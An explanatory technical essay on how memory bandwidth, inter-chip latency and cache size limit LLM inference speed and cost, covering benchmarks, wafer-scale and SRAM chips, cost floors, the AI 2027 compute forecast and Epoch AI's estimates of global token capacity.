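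Counting all of DeepSeek-V3's experts for every token would badly understate its speed. Eight chips at 4 TB/s could read the full 694 billion parameters that Sankaralingam lists only 46 times per second, so his figure of 522 tokens per second must count only active parameters. But he puts these at 61 billion, while DeepSeek gives 37 billion, and his total is also 23 billion above DeepSeek's 671 billion. The compressed attention cache probably explains his higher counts. To use it directly, serving software merges some of the attention matrices, and the merged ones are larger. With DeepSeek's count of active parameters, the ceiling for eight chips would be about 865 tokens per second.

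### What benchmarks imply about the delay

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) instead estimates the delay from measurements, by fitting a roofline model to 111 benchmark runs of Kimi K2.5, a trillion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, on Nvidia GPUs. In the best fit, the chips reach 65% of their peak arithmetic rate and 30% of their peak bandwidth, and every step takes an extra 5 ms regardless of batch size.

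The fixed delay of 5 ms per forward pass limits a system to 200 passes per second, however fast its memory is. Kimi K2.5 has 32 billion active parameters, or about 16 GB at 4 bits. Eight B200s, with a combined 64 TB/s, could in theory read that 4,000 times per second, or once every 0.25 ms. At the fitted efficiency of 30%, the read takes 0.8 ms, and adding the fixed delay lowers the speed to about 170 passes per second. Large batches require reading nearly all the experts, but the fixed delay can still take longer than the read on a big system. A GB200 rack with 72 chips reads all 500 GB of weights in 2.9 ms at the same efficiency, compared with the 5 ms delay.

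The 5 ms works out to about 80 µs for each of the model's roughly 60 layers, which is close to the 104 µs in Erdil's 405B example and far above Liminal's 4 or 5 µs. Besides synchronization, the 5 ms includes kernel scheduling and uneven loads on the experts, and it leaves out some of the time spent moving data between GPUs, which is reflected in the 30%. Epoch AI also fitted a single value to all the hardware and software in the sample.

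Better software can shorten the wait considerably. Shan, Nishball and Quilici (2026), in *Ultra-High Interactivity on NVIDIA GPUs?*, tested TileRT, which compiles the whole decode phase into one kernel that keeps running on all the GPUs. This extends the single-kernel approach of Spector's group to several chips, with the exchanges built into the kernel. One GPU can also do different work from the others, such as choosing which parts of the context attention should read. The test model was GLM-5, with 744 billion parameters at 8 bits, and a single user had eight B200s to themselves:

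| Prompt length | TileRT, 8-bit | Best conventional, 8-bit | Best conventional, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 494 tokens/s | 136 tokens/s | 256 tokens/s |
| 8,000 tokens | 340 tokens/s | 114 tokens/s | 181 tokens/s |

The 181 tokens per second came from a rack-scale GB300 system, in which each chip has fast links to 71 others. For a single user, those links didn't make up for slower software.

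Shan and colleagues put the ceiling for this model on eight B200s at 3,047 tokens per second and attribute the shortfall to latency. But that ceiling assumes 4-bit weights. At 8 bits, generating each token requires reading about 42 GB, which lowers the ceiling to roughly 1,500 tokens per second, so TileRT's best result is about a third of the limit. If TileRT drafts tokens, as several of the conventional systems did, it reaches an even smaller share of the limit. TileRT also serves only one request at a time per eight-GPU server, and its developers have to build a new schedule for each model architecture.

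Nvidia has reported more than 1,000 tokens per second for one user of Llama 4 Maverick on its Blackwell chips, using a specially trained draft model. Liminal estimates 1,300 for the same model on eight chips with half the B200's bandwidth. Current systems can therefore get near Liminal's figures for a small number of chips, but only with faster memory and speculative decoding.

Mixture-of-experts models can be split by placing whole experts on different chips, which is called expert parallelism. This requires less communication because a token's vector travels only to the chips that hold its experts. Delay still limits this kind of split, even when the aim is total output. In benchmarks of Kimi K2.5 by the research firm SemiAnalysis, the best configuration on ordinary B200 servers spread the experts over only four chips, which SemiAnalysis attributes to the latency of the network between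 servers. In a GB200 rack, configurations with up to 16 chips were practical and eight worked best, with a peak of 12,587 tokens per second per GPU, compared with 4,021 on the B200s.

### Keeping the weights on the chip

Some companies store the weights in SRAM, the fast memory on the processor itself, instead of HBM. Cerebras builds processors the size of a silicon wafer. Its CS-3 has 44 GB of SRAM with a bandwidth of 21,000 TB/s, according to Shan and colleagues. That is more than 6,000 times the bandwidth of an H100. Llama 3 8B would fit on one CS-3, with a ceiling of 1.3 million tokens per second. This ceiling doesn't predict the actual speed, because nearly everything else in a forward pass takes longer than reading the weights.

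Even so, Shan and colleagues write that Cerebras serves a dense 70-billion-parameter model faster than any eight-GPU server could. Memory bandwidth limits eight B200s to about 460 forward passes per second for such a model at 16 bits. Cerebras's disadvantage is memory capacity, since the model's 16-bit weights alone require four wafers.

Groq's chips are ordinary in size, and each first-generation chip holds only about 230 MB. In *SHIP*, Bitar, Vellora Vayalapra and colleagues report that a typical installation of GPT-OSS-120B on the company's public service used 576 chips. The weights took up about 63 GB, which would fit on a single H100, and the remaining 70 GB of memory was for KV caches.

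Spreading a model this thinly across chips would be impractical if they exchanged data as slowly as GPUs do. Groq's compiler schedules every instruction and transfer in advance, down to the clock cycle, so the chips don't have to check whether their neighbours are ready. A hop between two chips takes 0.3 µs, and any two chips in a group of 72 are at most three hops apart. Bitar and colleagues put complete exchanges between GPUs at 1 to 10 µs. Groq's links have about an eighth of the bandwidth of the B200's links, but they complete small exchanges sooner, and decoding at low batch sizes needs small exchanges.

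Groq can't split each layer across all its chips, so it splits layers across the chips in a group and connects the groups in a pipeline. For Qwen3-235B, the engineers tested 95 pipeline stages of 16 chips each. A single user's token is in only one stage at a time, so it gets the bandwidth of 16 chips, not all 1,520. The same applies to the GPT-OSS-120B installation, so its combined 10,616 TB/s is a poor measure of single-stream speed. To keep all the stages busy, the Qwen system handled up to 380 requests at once.

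For each model that Bitar's group compared, Groq completed requests faster on average than the next two fastest providers over a month in the autumn of 2025, counting both prompt processing and decoding. Long contexts reduce the design's total output because their caches fill the little SRAM that the weights leave free, so fewer users fit.

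## How cost and capacity estimates have used the rule since 2022

Providers pay for chips by the hour, so a limit on tokens per second also limits how cheap a token can be:

cost per token = chips × rent per chip-second × time per step ÷ tokens generated per step

In ordinary decoding, each step generates one token for every sequence in the batch. Erdil assumes that an H100 rents for $2 per hour, or $0.00056 per second. Running Llama 3 8B for a single user with 8,000 tokens of context, the chip can generate at most 196 tokens per second, so a million tokens cost at least $2.83. With 32 users, it can generate at most 2,160 tokens per second in total, which lowers the minimum cost to $0.26 per million tokens.

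Reading each user's cache costs $0.17 per million tokens at any batch size, so adding users can't push the cost below that. For this reason, Reiner Pope and his interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, expect little from a "slow mode" that would charge patient customers less. Batching adds little delay anyway. In Pope's example, a new pass starts every 20 ms whether or not the batch is full, so a request that just misses one gets its token within 40 ms.

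### Early estimates for large clusters

In 2022 Pope and colleagues at Google published *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference*, which plots cost per token against latency for three PaLM models on Google's TPU v4 chips. The fast end of each curve gives the 4, 13 and 32 ms per token mentioned above. The results apply to one chip and one family of models. Erdil also objects that work of this kind never compares performance with a theoretical best, so engineers can't tell how much improvement is still possible.

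In *How fast can we perform a forward pass?* (2022), Jacob Steinhardt analyzed theoretically how fast a model could run if it were spread over as many GPUs as were useful. His reason, given in a reply to a commenter, was that if future AI systems do research and development, their speed matters.

Steinhardt cut each weight matrix into square blocks, one per GPU. If a block is too small, the GPU spends longer reading memory than doing arithmetic. With 16-bit numbers, an arithmetic rate C and a memory bandwidth M, the two times are equal when the block's side and the batch size are both 3C/M. One matrix multiplication then takes:

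time per multiplication = 54 × C² ÷ M³

The formula leaves out the model's width because a wider model uses more GPUs. For an A100, it gives 0.7 microseconds per multiplication. Network limits between machines raise this to 1.2 microseconds, and Steinhardt allowed 4 to 5 after adding latency and imperfect utilization. At that rate, the 160 consecutive multiplications in Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model, take about 0.7 ms per forward pass, compared with the 250 ms or so a person takes to read a word.

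He also calculated that quadrupling the speed would double the cost per token. Shrinking both the block and the batch by a factor of k leaves each GPU with 1/k³ of the arithmetic, but utilization falls to 1/k of its former level, so the pass finishes k² times faster.

The weak point in Steinhardt's estimate is the delay between chips. His scheme needed 512 to 2,048 GPUs, and he put latency at 1 to 2 microseconds per multiplication, though he warned that it might grow as the blocks got smaller. Erdil's later timings for H100 servers imply about 39 microseconds for an exchange in a 512-GPU system. At one exchange per multiplication, the chips would wait 6 ms per token, about nine times Steinhardt's total for the whole pass. Google's best time for PaLM 62B, a model of similar size, was 13 ms. The delay also reduces the benefit of faster memory. Doubling the bandwidth makes a pass eight times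 as fast in Steinhardt's formula but shortens it by about 20% in Erdil's.

### How many users a service needs

Before building his latency model, Erdil used the rule in *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference* (2023) to argue that large providers have a cost advantage. He considered a model with 1.6 trillion 8-bit weights on 20 H100s, where reading the weights takes 27 ms and the arithmetic for one user takes 0.05 ms. He concluded that a provider needs about 1,000 simultaneous users to keep the chips reasonably busy. If each person uses the service for 10 minutes a day (1/144 of the day), the provider needs 144,000 users in total, and perhaps close to a million to keep the batches full around the clock. Someone running the model alone might pay a thousand times as much per token.

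The figure of 1,000 users is too high for a dense model. Erdil's own times, 27 ms and 0.05 ms, balance at around 500 users, because each weight needs two operations. He also assumed about 3,000 trillion operations per second, compared with 1,979 trillion in the figures used above. His 2025 formula for the critical batch size gives 295. However, people spend much of their ten minutes reading and typing, so fewer users are waiting for tokens at any moment than have the service open.

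Pope's estimate of the minimum efficient scale, from the interview with Patel, is for a mixture-of-experts model. He multiplied a batch of about 2,000 sequences by 64 passes per second to get 128,000 tokens per second. With DeepSeek-V3's actual ratio of total to active parameters, his method gives a batch of about 5,400 and 346,000 tokens per second. Applying Erdil's ten minutes a day to all of these figures gives:

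| Estimate | Simultaneous users | Total users |
|---|---|---|
| Erdil, 2023 | 1,000 | 144,000 |
| Dense model, 2025 formula | 295 | 42,000 |
| Pope, 2026 | 2,000 | 288,000 |
| Pope's method with DeepSeek-V3's actual ratio | 5,400 | 778,000 |

Sparse models have raised the number of customers a provider needs, but that number is still small for the largest companies. Epoch AI estimates that Google generates around 130 million output tokens per second, nearly 400 times the corrected minimum.

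### A price floor for long contexts

At long contexts, reading the cache sets a minimum cost per token, which Erdil calculated for Mistral Large 2, a dense model with 123 billion parameters. Its cache takes up about 360 KB per token of context, or 36 GB at 100,000 tokens. An H100 takes 10.9 ms to read that much for each token it generates, which at $2 per hour comes to $6.06 per million tokens. Splitting the cache over more chips shortens the read but raises the hourly cost in proportion, so the cost per token stays the same.

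At this context length, the caches of seven users together take up more memory than the model's 244 GB of weights. DeepSeek-V3's compressed cache is about a sixth as large by Erdil's figures, which lowers the floor to about $1.

The $6.06 floor for Mistral Large 2 is based on one token per read of the cache. With speculative decoding at 3.4 tokens per pass, the floor falls to about $1.80, and an 8-bit cache would halve that. A provider can also mix long requests with short ones to give the arithmetic units work during the reads, though Erdil expects only limited gains. The $6.06 figure is also based on the chip's full rated bandwidth. At the 75% Erdil considers realistic, the cost rises to $8.08.

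### A million AI researchers

*AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research, also uses the rule to estimate how fast those systems would run. Its computing supplement, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6% of its computing power to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human thinking speed, or 500 words per second.

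Dean calculated speeds from memory bandwidth, using a chip that doesn't exist. It has the area of 60 H100s, 17.8 TB of memory and a bandwidth of 720 TB/s. The model starts 2027 with the equivalent of 10 trillion dense parameters, which take up 5 TB at 4 bits, and each copy has a 25 GB cache for 20,000 tokens of context. Dean worked through two extremes:

| | Many copies | Fast copies |
|---|---|---|
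| Chips per instance of the model | 1 | 10 |
| Copies per instance | 440 | 10 |
| Read per pass | 16 TB | 5.3 TB |
| Speed | 45 tokens/s | 1,350 tokens/s |

Dean forecasts that in early 2027, 4,000 chips will run 300,000 copies of a model at 230 tokens per second each. Memory bandwidth alone is enough to derive that speed. If four chips share one instance and serve 300 copies, each pass reads 12.5 TB at 2,880 TB/s. That allows 230 passes per second, each producing one token per copy.

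That leaves no time for the chips to exchange results. Dean acknowledges he didn't fully account for communication, but is fairly confident that it would make little difference. With 250 layers, the delay of about 4 microseconds per layer in Sankaralingam's model would lower the speed to 187 tokens per second. The 104 microseconds per layer that Erdil's formulas give for Llama 3.1 405B on H100 servers would lower it to 33 tokens per second. Dean's confidence is reasonable only if the imagined chip has much faster links than those servers.

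The scenario's speeds also depend on assumed research progress. They reach 430 tokens per second by the last quarter of 2027, although the bandwidth available per copy has risen by only 25%. Most of the gain comes from shrinking the model from 10 trillion to 2 trillion parameters without making it less capable.

The headline implies a higher total speed than the detailed forecast. For that last quarter, Dean lists 600,000 copies at 430 tokens per second each, or 258 million tokens per second in total. A million copies at 500 words per second would generate roughly 670 million tokens per second, assuming three-quarters of a word per token. The detailed figures are averages over the quarter, which may explain part of the gap.

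Estimates of how many digital workers a company could run also depend heavily on what each worker has to do. Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) concluded in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* that OpenAI already had enough computing power for tens of millions of digital workers, but only on a narrow set of tasks.

### Working backwards from prices

In the interview with Patel, Pope used the rule in reverse, inferring from companies' prices how they run their models. He argued that competition pushes prices close to costs. Pope is chief executive of MatX, a startup that designs AI chips, and Patel is an investor in it.

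Patel began with "fast mode", an option from several coding services that generates tokens 2.5 times as fast for 6 times the price. Pope said the main explanation was smaller batches. He added that customers can't exceed the hardware's bandwidth limit by paying more.

Smaller batches could explain the price, but they could explain many other prices equally well. In the earlier example of Llama 3 8B at 8,000 tokens, going from 61 users to 16 makes each user 2.4 times as fast and raises the cost per token to only 1.6 times as much. Going from 32 users to 1 makes the remaining user 2.9 times as fast at 11 times the cost per token. Charging 6 times the price for 2.5 times the speed would match the increase in cost if reading the weights took about 36% of a normal step and the provider cut the batch to one-fifteenth of its normal size.

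The price may equally reflect what customers will pay. To match the speeds and prices that providers offered in 2024, Erdil had to assume that a token's value grows with roughly the cube of its speed. On that assumption, tokens that arrive 2.5 times as fast are worth nearly 16 times as much, so a provider could charge 6 times the price even if its costs had risen far less.

Pope and Patel took output tokens to cost about five times as much as input tokens. Since arithmetic limits prefill and memory limits decode, they inferred that memory reads in decode take about five times as long as the arithmetic. Erdil had predicted a ratio of three, which matched what OpenAI charged for GPT-4o in 2024. He expected Llama 3 70B to use at least 50% of the chip's arithmetic capacity on input and about 17% on output.

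A markup doesn't affect this ratio if it is the same for input and output. A more serious problem is that input and output processing often share the same chip time. With chunked prefill, serving software processes pieces of new prompts during decode steps, using arithmetic capacity that would otherwise go unused. The provider can then divide the cost of that time between input and output however it likes.

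Pope's most specific inference came from Gemini 3.1, which Patel said costs 50% more for prompts above 200,000 tokens. Pope assumed that the surcharge starts roughly where reading the cache begins to take longer than the arithmetic. If the batch is large enough to ignore the weight reads, the batch size cancels out and the two times are equal when:

cache bytes per token = active parameters ÷ (300 × context length)

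The 300 is the number of multiplications the chip can do per byte it reads. With a guess of 100 billion active parameters, the formula gives about 1.7 KB.

If the real model has twice as many active parameters, the estimate doubles. The estimate also depends on the number format. The figure of 300 multiplications per byte is right for 8-bit arithmetic on an H100, but 16-bit arithmetic would give about 3.3 KB and 4-bit about 0.8 KB. Google may also have set the threshold at 200,000 for reasons unrelated to memory.

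The result of 1.7 KB per token is also very small compared with the caches of open models. Kimi K2.6, which has 32 billion active parameters, stores about 33 KB per token at 8 bits. By Pope's formula, reading its cache would take longer than the weight arithmetic beyond 3,200 tokens of context. Pope considered 1.7 KB plausible, if a little low, because a model can share one cache between many layers or read only part of it. If Gemini reads only part of its cache, 1.7 KB is the amount it reads per token of context, and the stored cache could be much larger.

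Pope was more tentative about the prices for keeping a cache between requests, which depend on whether it is kept for five minutes or an hour. He argued that a type of storage makes economic sense when reading all of it takes about as long as the customer wants to keep the data. Reading all of it takes about 20 ms for HBM, perhaps a minute for flash and an hour for spinning disks. He therefore guessed that providers use flash and disks, though he was surprised that anyone would still use disks for this. The two durations could just as easily be round numbers that customers find convenient.

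### What the world's chips could produce

In May 2026, Epoch AI used the rule to estimate how many tokens all of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips could generate. Nvidia had sold about 3.4 million of them by the end of 2025, and they made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI assumed that all the chips run Kimi K2.6 in racks of 72 and that each user gets at least 35 tokens per second.

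A GB200 rack has a combined bandwidth of 576 TB/s and can read the model's 500 GB of weights in 0.87 ms. For a request with 8,000 input and 1,000 output tokens, reading the weights for all 1,000 decode steps takes 868 ms, and reading each user's cache adds 0.5 ms. Processing the prompt adds about 1 ms of arithmetic per user. With chunked prefill, this arithmetic overlaps with the memory reads. Above about 870 users per rack, the arithmetic takes longer than the reads, so bandwidth is no longer the limit, even though it dominates the decode phase.

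After adding speculative decoding and the efficiency losses fitted to benchmarks, Epoch AI arrived at these totals:

| Input and output tokens per request | Output tokens per second, all chips |
|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 500 million |

The lowest figure is probably too low for AI agents, whose long contexts are the reason for including it. For simplicity, Epoch AI treats each request as a single turn, in which the chips process all 128,000 input tokens from scratch for every 1,000 tokens of output. An agent usually adds a little to the same context at each turn, so the provider can keep most of the cache. All three totals also depend on model size, which is unknown for the leading closed models.

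The estimate also casts doubt on Pope's assumption that prices are close to costs. Epoch AI puts a GB200 rack at 400,000 output tokens per second for the shortest requests. At $2 per GPU-hour, the rough figure Pope used, the rack costs $144 per hour and generates a million output tokens for about 10 cents, including the work of processing the prompts. Moonshot charges $4.00 per million for its model Kimi K2.6. Even if the newer chips rent for several times as much, most of that price remains unexplained. Epoch AI nevertheless guesses that Moonshot sells close to cost and that OpenAI keeps a gross margin of about 50%. Both guesses could be right only if real services get far fewer tokens out of their chips than the model predicts, for example because they run older hardware or leave it idle for many hours.

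On the demand side, Google reported processing 1.2 billion tokens per second, probably counting both input and output. Software engineers could account for another 200 million to 4 billion output tokens per second if all those who use AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple. The chips could meet the upper figure with medium-length requests but not with the longest ones. Demand was growing about tenfold a year by Epoch AI's measures.

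Supply was growing more slowly. Total memory bandwidth was rising 4.1-fold a year and arithmetic capacity 3.4-fold. The slower of the two eventually becomes the limit, so Epoch AI projected that the number of tokens the world's chips can generate would grow about 3.4-fold a year, with little difference between short and long contexts.

According to a November 2026 analysis by Jason Li, listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, agentic inference capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Li's index compares chips by their memory and the links between chips as well as their arithmetic capacity. In the earlier May projection, the capacity to serve long requests had grown no faster than arithmetic capacity.
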